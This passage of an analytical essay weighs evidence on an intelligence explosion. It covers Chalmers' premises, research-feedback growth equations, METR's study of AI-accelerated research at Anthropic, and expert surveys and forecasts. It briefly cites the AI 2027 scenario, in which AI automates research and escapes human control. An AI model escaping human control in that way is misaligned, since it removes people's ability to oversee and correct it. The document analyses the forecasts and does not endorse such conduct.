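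The remaining 64 hours may shrink eventually, but people often have to reorganize their work first. Electric motors already worked when factories began installing them in the late nineteenth century, but the largest gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors.

Bottlenecks explain a small rise in releases less well for a superintelligence than for a very good programmer. A superintelligence would also be better than people at reviewing code, testing products and finding customers, so it could do much of the other 64 hours of work itself. It would still have to wait for construction and for laws and customers' habits to change. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a rise as small as 30 percent has probability 0.2 if a superintelligence is in wide use and 0.9 if none is. Seeing such a small rise would then divide the odds that a superintelligence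 is in wide use by 4.5, far less than the factor of 90 for a system that can't learn a job. It would hardly affect the odds that AI is on a trend toward superintelligence, because slow economic effects are about equally likely at this stage whether the trend continues or stops.

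## Whether AI-assisted AI research supports a step beyond human level

Measures based on time horizons, pull requests and freelance projects all compare AI with work that people already do. If those trends continued until a model could do anything a skilled researcher does in a year, that model would be AGI or close to it. Predicting superintelligence requires a further premise, because a trend toward matching people is not by itself a reason to expect a machine far better than any of them.

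Some people argue that human level is not a natural stopping point, so whatever gets AI that far should take it further. Others argue for recursive self-improvement, in which AI capable of AI research improves itself and each improved version makes the next improvement sooner. In 2026, AI companies and outside researchers began to publish figures relevant to this process.

### Good's argument and Chalmers' version

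I. J. Good expected an intelligence explosion because an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He assumed that this machine had already surpassed everyone. He also compared it with individuals, but teams design frontier models. A machine slightly better than the best engineer might still contribute less than a company full of engineers, unless its owner could run thousands of copies.

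In 2010 Chalmers split the argument into premises that people can dispute separately:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine of at least human-level intelligence.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers concluded that there will be AI++, his term for superintelligence. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also made an exception for "defeaters", such as a war, a ban or a decision not to build the next machine.

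For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that engineers could in principle emulate, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees because he thinks human mathematicians do something no computer can. His view has become harder to defend now that AI systems have helped solve open problems in mathematics. The trends in benchmarks and time horizons are evidence for this first premise, and over most of their range they support only this premise.

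The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can improve it to produce something more intelligent. Having children creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since parents cannot have ever cleverer children by trying harder. Training neural networks has been very extendible so far. The objection is that further improvements to training might stop producing more intelligent models near human level, if the models have learned all they can from what people wrote.

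The third premise needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than they are, but it can only build one 5 percent more intelligent than itself, which can only build one 2.5 percent more intelligent, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than the one before it, but none is more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the people who built the first.

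Chalmers answers the objection that "10 percent more intelligent" means nothing by pointing out that his argument needs only some ability that helps to create more of itself, such as skill at AI research. But the argument then needs a separate claim connecting that skill with everything else people mean by intelligence. An explosion in AI research ability would produce a superintelligence only if ability in law, medicine and political judgment improved along with it, and the correlations between benchmark scores are limited evidence that it would.

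### Human level as a stopping point

The other argument does not depend on feedback. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and its fastest nerve fibers carry signals at little more than 100 meters a second. A data center has none of these limits. In Go, AI kept improving past human level. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol five months later, and in 2017 a successor beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

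AlphaGo could keep improving because the rules of Go determine who wins, whether or not anyone understands the moves. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and companies then reward them for answers that pass a test or please a judge. Companies can use a proof checker to reward better mathematics indefinitely, but a human judge can't reward a better essay or business plan if she can't tell that it is better. So although no law of physics sets a limit at human level, that level may be a real obstacle in fields where people are the only judges.

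This argument makes AI+ quite plausible in fields with verifiable results. It provides little evidence about AI++ or the speed of improvement, since a technology can pass human level and then improve by one percent a year.

### When feedback makes progress accelerate

Economists have a simple equation for whether research on a technology speeds up or slows down:

g = c × S<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

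A is the level of the technology, here the quality of AI software, and g is the growth rate of A. S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the technology advances. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29 percent.

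Now suppose AI does the research, so that S grows in proportion to A. Replacing S with A makes g proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

| λ | β | Growth rate after A doubles | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 15% higher | 13% shorter |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | The same | The same |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 19% lower | 23% longer |

In the bottom row, AI does all the research on AI and the feedback is real, but progress still slows down. In the top row, the doublings come so quickly that A becomes infinite after 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. No real technology can do that, so the equation would have to stop holding before then, when electricity, chips or something else ran short.

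The history of computer chips shows why it matters that S grows with A. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Over that period, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. The steady pace implies that β was roughly a fifth of λ. That easily satisfies the condition for explosive growth, but chip progress never exploded, because better chips did not increase the number of chip designers in proportion.

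AI could be different, since a better model is in a sense also a better researcher. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, follows the loop in three stages: better models supply more research labor, more labor raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He is least sure about the middle stage, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and AI does not make chips appear. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this:

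software progress = labor<sup>0.55</sup> × computing power for experiments<sup>0.45</sup>

If labor and computing power both grew in proportion to A, the exponents would add up to 1, and progress would accelerate as long as β was less than 1. If only labor grew, β would have to be less than 0.55. Whether there is an explosion could therefore depend on how many chips a company can buy. Nobody has measured β for frontier AI well enough to tell whether it is below either threshold.

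An intelligence explosion requires the speed-up in research to keep growing. A twofold speed-up, even one entirely due to AI, does not show that this condition holds. If research doubles in speed and stays at that speed, progress on the graph follows a steeper straight line. The table measures progress in years of research at the old pace.

| Years since the speed-up | Pace stays at twice the old one | Pace doubles again every year |
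|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 30 |

After one year the two cases are identical. According to the equation, even the growth in the middle column takes some effort to sustain, because each improvement makes the next one harder. A single doubling of S would raise the growth rate for a while before A<sup>−β</sup> brought it down again.

### What METR found at Anthropic

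METR published its study of Anthropic on November 5, 2026. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

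Most METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the analyst's choices, such as which models to include. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave METR ratios from 1.1, or hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

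METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. It is confident that the company did not simply scale up its training runs faster than before, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, although there are signs that it will soon contribute more by itself. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR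 concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AI research therefore still involves people and remains far from the self-improving machine that Good described.

METR says its estimate could be too high because the index favors tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow and makes a poor baseline. It says the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates had risen again just before the study ended.

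### Evidence the public cannot see

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a sensible reason, but it would also be convenient for Anthropic if the evidence were weak. METR was still allowed to say when a conclusion depended on removed material, and it did so.

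The conclusion that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster is fairly safe, because METR published the graph and the blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the change is visible in Epoch's ordinary index, without any of Anthropic's private data. The claim that AI caused most of the rise is much harder to check, since the public has to rely on METR's account of what the internal records suggest. METR itself writes that much of this material has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together.

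The least reliable claim is that no bottleneck will hold back the speed-up in AI research. An intelligence explosion depends on this claim more than on the others, because the speed-up would have to keep growing. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it says it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic also removed the analysis of the bottlenecks, according to thezvi.

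METR's judgment still deserves a good deal of weight because METR is more independent than Anthropic and, as thezvi reports, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. But METR saw only what Anthropic chose to show it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR described its "pipeline of information" as relatively narrow and said Anthropic had turned down a few of its requests.

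Suppose, using invented numbers, that METR would have a 0.8 probability of concluding that AI was the main cause if this were true, and a 0.4 probability if it were false, since staff enthusiasm and a steep graph might persuade it anyway. The ratio is 2, so that conclusion should raise a reader's probability from 50 to 67 percent. That is a far larger change than a chief executive's announcement would justify, but far smaller than a public proof check can justify.

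### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic had been publishing its own estimates of how much AI speeds up its research for months. Its public risk report of August said that the speedup was considerable, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The central estimate there was just under 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97, which is so close to 2 that the public wording is an odd way to describe it.

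METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risks. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

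In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document Anthropic publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The first figure is a lower bound, and the other two are estimates of the same change from different sets of models, so the three together do not establish a rising trend.

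Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" covers work that Claude did under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models for the rating. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74 percent, or smaller, because people have to supervise the work it leads.

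The figure also has a ceiling, so extending the trend can take it no higher than 100 percent. Reaching 100 percent would show that Claude could run AI research at Anthropic to the company's satisfaction. That would be a historic event, but it would not show whether Claude did the research better than people had.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff have no such ceiling, and their results have risen steeply. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that employees said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and that the average answer for Mythos was four times. In October, those who used the strongest internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive. METR regards the October answers, which came from informal Slack polls, as very weak evidence. Redwood Research had already asked, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees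 4x more productive*, what question employees were given and how long they spent answering it.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Surveys elsewhere give much lower figures. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew how badly people had judged their speed in its earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

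Anthropic's code output points the same way as the surveys. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR infers from this that researchers' effective output has plausibly more than doubled. He reasons that faster coding could not have raised the amount of useful code so much if the rest of their work were a strict bottleneck. His argument assumes the extra code was worth writing, and others at METR disagree with him.

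### Other explanations of the acceleration

nostalgebraist's explanation is that Anthropic got the benefit of an older breakthrough late. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then far too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. Their rate of improvement doubled in late 2025 instead, so each company has sped up once, by a similar amount and at a different time. If large-scale reinforcement learning explains OpenAI's speed-up, it could explain Anthropic's too.

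This explanation fits awkward facts in METR's own account, including the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together and the role of other causes in late 2025. Epoch AI also found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described progress in general better than a single curve did. However, the same graph would appear if AI assistance had caused Anthropic's change and reinforcement learning had caused OpenAI's. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

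In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a sudden gain with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. A larger model could produce a jump like this without anyone doing research faster. Todd, writing before METR's study, thought that AI had helped Anthropic's researchers but probably not enough to explain Mythos. A jump would still leave some acceleration, but feedback would have to account for about a third less of it, an extra 0.63 times the old rate instead of an extra 0.9.

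The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute the acceleration to increased spending. Money can buy chips, data and people whether or not AI is any good at research, so it raises S in the growth equation from outside. METR's finding about training runs does not rule this out, because companies also spend computing power on experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing power, and that accounting for this extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

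Greenblatt's formula shows how much difference this makes. If half of Anthropic's progress used to come from larger training runs and half from better software, software progress would have to triple to double the overall pace, with training runs growing as before. Without extra computing power for experiments, that would take more than seven times as much research labor. If computing power for experiments also tripled, three times as much labor would be enough, and labor would account for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that share by METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the gain to AI.

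Whether 44 or 80 is the right figure depends partly on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI indirectly caused that part too. But the distinction matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion, because software can improve itself in a data center overnight, whereas a feedback loop that depends on buying chips is limited by how quickly factories can produce them and investors can fund them.

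In July, METR introduced a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could become self-sustaining. In September, Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues concluded that it was not self-sustaining yet. This is compatible with METR's study of Anthropic, because AI can account for most of a twofold speed-up while λ is still below β. In that case, the pace would slow if no more money and chips arrived.

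Davidson makes a similar distinction. After METR's study, he thinks full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but he changed his mind only moderately about whether an explosion would follow. He thinks the study rules out the view that limited computing power keeps extra labor from helping much, since labor seems to have helped already, but doesn't rule out computing power becoming a bottleneck later. He also notes that automating AI research would probably make progress two or three times faster, even if progress never accelerated further.

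### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The explanations agree about the past year, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help with research | The pace rises again as models improve | Teams without the newest models progress just as fast |
| Reinforcement learning that reached Anthropic late | The new pace stays constant | A second increase with no new training method |
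| A jump with Mythos | The pace settles nearer the old one | Later models keep well above that line |
| Spending on computing power and staff | The pace follows the budget | The pace keeps rising while the budget is flat |

Another year of scores would help, but a second increase could have several causes. A better test would be for Anthropic to assign some research teams at random to last year's model for two months, then compare how much they improved the software with how much the other teams did. METR tried something similar with outside developers, but reported in February that the results had become unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (METR, 2026). An employer could overcome that problem, though a company racing its competitors might be reluctant to slow down half its researchers.

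Companies could also publish how much computing power they use for experiments, separately from training runs, along with their research headcount and how much their software improves each year. With a few years of these figures, economists could estimate λ and β instead of guessing. Some of this is commercially sensitive, but companies could hide the actual amounts by publishing the figures as an index that starts at 100. Naam points out that Anthropic has not released data on AI use as detailed as OpenAI's.

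Even a good estimate of λ and β would describe only the speed of AI research, not how far AI can go beyond human level. To test that, researchers could collect research proposals from AI and from leading scientists, hide who wrote each one, carry out a random sample from each group, and compare how much they improve models. If the AI's proposals led to much larger improvements, and the gap widened with each new generation of AI, that would be direct evidence for Chalmers' third premise, at least in AI research.

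## What expert surveys and forecasts add

Nobody has run such an experiment, so people who want a date for superintelligence often rely on what experts expect. If a survey found that most AI researchers expected superintelligence by 2040, it would show what they believe, which is only indirect evidence about machines. The strength of that evidence depends on how much researchers know that other people don't, and on how well they have predicted AI before.

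Few surveys mention superintelligence, because researchers disagree about what the word means and survey designers need a milestone that all respondents read in the same way. When Bostrom and his fellow philosopher Vincent Müller planned a survey in 2012, they avoided terms like "singularity" that might make the questionnaire seem to come from one camp. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

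### Surveys that ask about superintelligence

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wrote to four groups with 549 members in all, and 170 people replied. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of existing by 2040. Unlike most surveyors, Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that, once HLMI exists, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within 30. "Most professions" is a lower bar than "virtually all domains", but the question is still about something like superintelligence.

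| Group | Replies | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Members of a Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75 percent depends heavily on attendees of the AGI conferences, who sent 42 percent of the replies. Averaging the four groups' medians gives 64 percent. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) makes a similar criticism, pointing out that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts and that the AGI group was the most likely to reply and gave the earliest forecasts.

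People who thought the subject silly may not have replied to Müller and Bostrom's survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not answered, and three did. Those three did not give especially late dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but they are too few to show whether the missing replies skewed the results. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception", not to get well-founded predictions.

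In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni sent Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and asked when they expected it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. "More than 25 years" could mean 26 or 500, so the answers show only that few of the respondents thought superintelligence was near.

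AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 and has asked them about AI that is "vastly better than humans across all professions". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in the 2023 survey, the median probability of such AI was 10 percent within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 60 percent within 30 years. A quite different sample, surveyed ten years earlier, also gave 10 percent to the fast step beyond human level and a better-than-even probability to the slow one. Respondents in both surveys were guessing about what would follow an event that had not happened. Only about a tenth of AI Impacts' respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, according to its *FAQ*.

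The most recent poll to use the word "superintelligence" is one of the weakest. In early October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about superintelligence, which it defined much as Bostrom does. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 5.9 percent said it already existed, while 20.6 percent expected it in six to ten years. The 5.9 percent is about six people, and even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from 3 to 12 percent. The poll does suggest that few researchers believed superintelligence already existed, at a time when GPT-6 Astra was on sale.

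### All tasks by 2042, all occupations by 2098

AI Impacts' main question uses a stricter version of HLMI, the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A separate question is about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. In both, respondents should consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50 percent probability. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, and the rest come from Grace and colleagues.

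| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The difference makes little sense. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should not be later. Differences between the groups of respondents can't explain it, since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they mention some differences between the questions. Before the question on all occupations, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs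 that are hard to automate probably leads people to give later dates than thinking about tasks in general.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. In 2023, the first group's answers put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

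Nobody knows which wording better captures what researchers think, and many may have had no definite view before answering. Anyone who quotes 2042 without 2098 is choosing one of two answers to nearly the same question. Changes over time are more trustworthy than the dates, because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost constant. Both dates were earlier in the 2023 survey than in the previous one, and earlier again in the 2024 survey.

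The 2042 forecast is for HLMI, not superintelligence. HLMI covers every task, including folding laundry and wiring a house, which a superintelligence might do badly or not at all. Machines only slightly better than ordinary workers would also qualify as HLMI. Multiplying the even chance of HLMI by 2042 by the 60 percent chance of vastly better machines within the 30 years after that gives a rough estimate of at least a 30 percent chance of superintelligence by 2072. This estimate mixes answers from different people and different years, but it shows that these surveys are far from predicting superintelligence this decade.

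The combined forecast can also hide disagreement. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If half of the respondents were certain that a milestone would be reached in 2030 and the other half were certain of 2100, the average would show a 50 percent chance of reaching it by any year in between, even though no respondent expected it in those years.

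### Who answers, and how old the answers are

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and about 10 percent responded. After removing people invited by mistake, it analyzed 1,580 replies. Because response rates are low, critics suspect that people with strong views answer more often. AI Impacts replies that its invitations don't mention risk, that it pays respondents, and that 95 percent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. It also found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner. Their underrepresentation biases the survey's forecast toward a later date.

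A bigger problem is that the survey probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in those six venues. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier laboratories. The interviews can't establish why. The laboratory staff may be better informed, since they use models the public hasn't seen, but people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic and to own shares in it afterwards.

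The survey was also out of date when AI Impacts published it in September 2026, because respondents had answered in December 2024. Between those dates, the longest 50 percent time horizon on METR's chart grew about 60-fold. The researchers who gave the date of 2042 had seen almost none of the evidence people now debate.

Expert forecasts can move later as well as earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey that included some researchers who had also taken part in 2016. The year by which this group gave HLMI an even chance had moved from 2062 to 2076. They had become more cautious after three more years of work on AI, just before large language models took off.

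*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether recent surveys reflect real learning or a long habit of predicting that AGI is 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 and 2024 surveys fit the habit, with dates 24 and 18 years ahead. But the 2016 survey's date was 45 years ahead. If researchers had kept predicting the same wait, the 2024 survey's date would have been eight years later than the 2016 one. It was 19 years earlier, so they seem to have responded to something, whether progress in the laboratory or the publicity around ChatGPT.

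### Two panels on AGI

In March 2025 the AAAI's panel on the future of AI research published a survey that asked about the route to AGI rather than the date. Of the 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Critics of the AI industry often quote this figure. It is good evidence that most academics did not then believe AI companies had all the methods they needed, but it doesn't show when they expected AGI. Someone could doubt current approaches and still expect a new one within three years. It is also unclear what counts as "current". Reasoning models were a few months old at the time, and a respondent might have regarded the large-scale reinforcement learning used to train them as part of current approaches or as the new approach that was needed.

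The Forecasting Research Institute asked for dates, and its answers are much fresher. It runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. (A footnote in the same post gives a stricter definition, which requires the system to beat the top human performance.)

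The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' forecasts therefore imply a 40 percent chance by 2050, which is half of 80 percent. The common summary "experts expect AGI in 2050" leaves out the condition.

| Year | Chance of AGI if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
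|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057. This date is approximate because the calculation multiplies the medians of two separate questions. The panel was also predicting when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it first does.

### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can enter a prediction and change it at any time, so its forecasts stay more current than surveys. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median date for AGI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus also writes detailed conditions for settling each question. One of its long-running AGI questions requires a single system to pass a long, adversarial Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car. These conditions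 make the forecast checkable, but a system that surpassed every living scientist would still fail if it could not assemble the car. The forecasters are volunteers, and those who choose to answer AGI questions probably find the idea more plausible than most people do.

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is one of the few groups that forecast superintelligence itself. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and soon escapes human control. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks", very close to Bostrom's definition.

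Their model starts with an easier milestone, the "automated coder". An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much additional computing power and algorithmic improvement this requires, then simulates how far automated research would speed up further progress. The simulation depends on how quickly research gets harder, which nobody has measured well. The forecast of the automated coder is therefore better supported than the forecast of superintelligence that follows from it.

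Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, the project published another update, and Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all", Mother Jones reports. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi, a sympathetic reader, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 a little below 50 percent and presents this as a disagreement with the project. He thinks some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

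The Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI is more than 20 years later than Kokotajlo's date for an intelligence explosion. Different definitions can't explain much of this gap, because Kokotajlo's milestone is the more demanding one. The two forecasts make different assumptions about feedback, and the best available way to check them is to compare how accurate each kind of forecaster has been so far.

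### Track records

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but the same people have made near-term forecasts that can be scored. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6 percent chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. Neither expertise in AI nor expertise in forecasting was enough to predict this, although knowing about AI seems to have helped a little.

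In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers to predict when AI could do each of 39 tasks. They gave AI at least an even chance of doing each task within ten years, except for six. One of the six was solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which AI systems did in 2026 with human help.

Ajeya Cotra's forecasting errors are especially informative because she published her reasoning. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best model in January could do about half of the software tasks that take a person five hours. The long-run trend implied that this task length would reach slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours because recent progress looked faster, and gave a 60 percent chance that the figure would fall between 15 and 40 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours,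 and in March she wrote that her guess for December was now more than 100 hours.

| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | 8.6% likely | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI researchers: a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | 2023 | Even odds only after 2033 | 2026, with human help |
| Cotra: 50% horizon at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by September |
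| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

In the last row, the survey was still open when METR added the model that nearly reached the year-end forecast. According to thezvi, Greenblatt likewise expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times. thezvi says this is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, which many people considered absurdly fast when it appeared.

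Cotra may have overcorrected, though. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September, it will be about 85 hours at the end of December, below her revised guess. METR has since changed its tasks, so the comparison is rough.

The table is also a biased sample. Its rows all concern mathematics and software, where progress has been fastest, and people remember surprises better than forecasts that came true. Researchers have been too optimistic in other areas. In 2016 they gave AI an even chance of folding laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022. When AI Impacts repeated 18 of its 2016 task questions in later surveys, researchers gave later dates for 15 of them. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

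### From a benchmark error to a date

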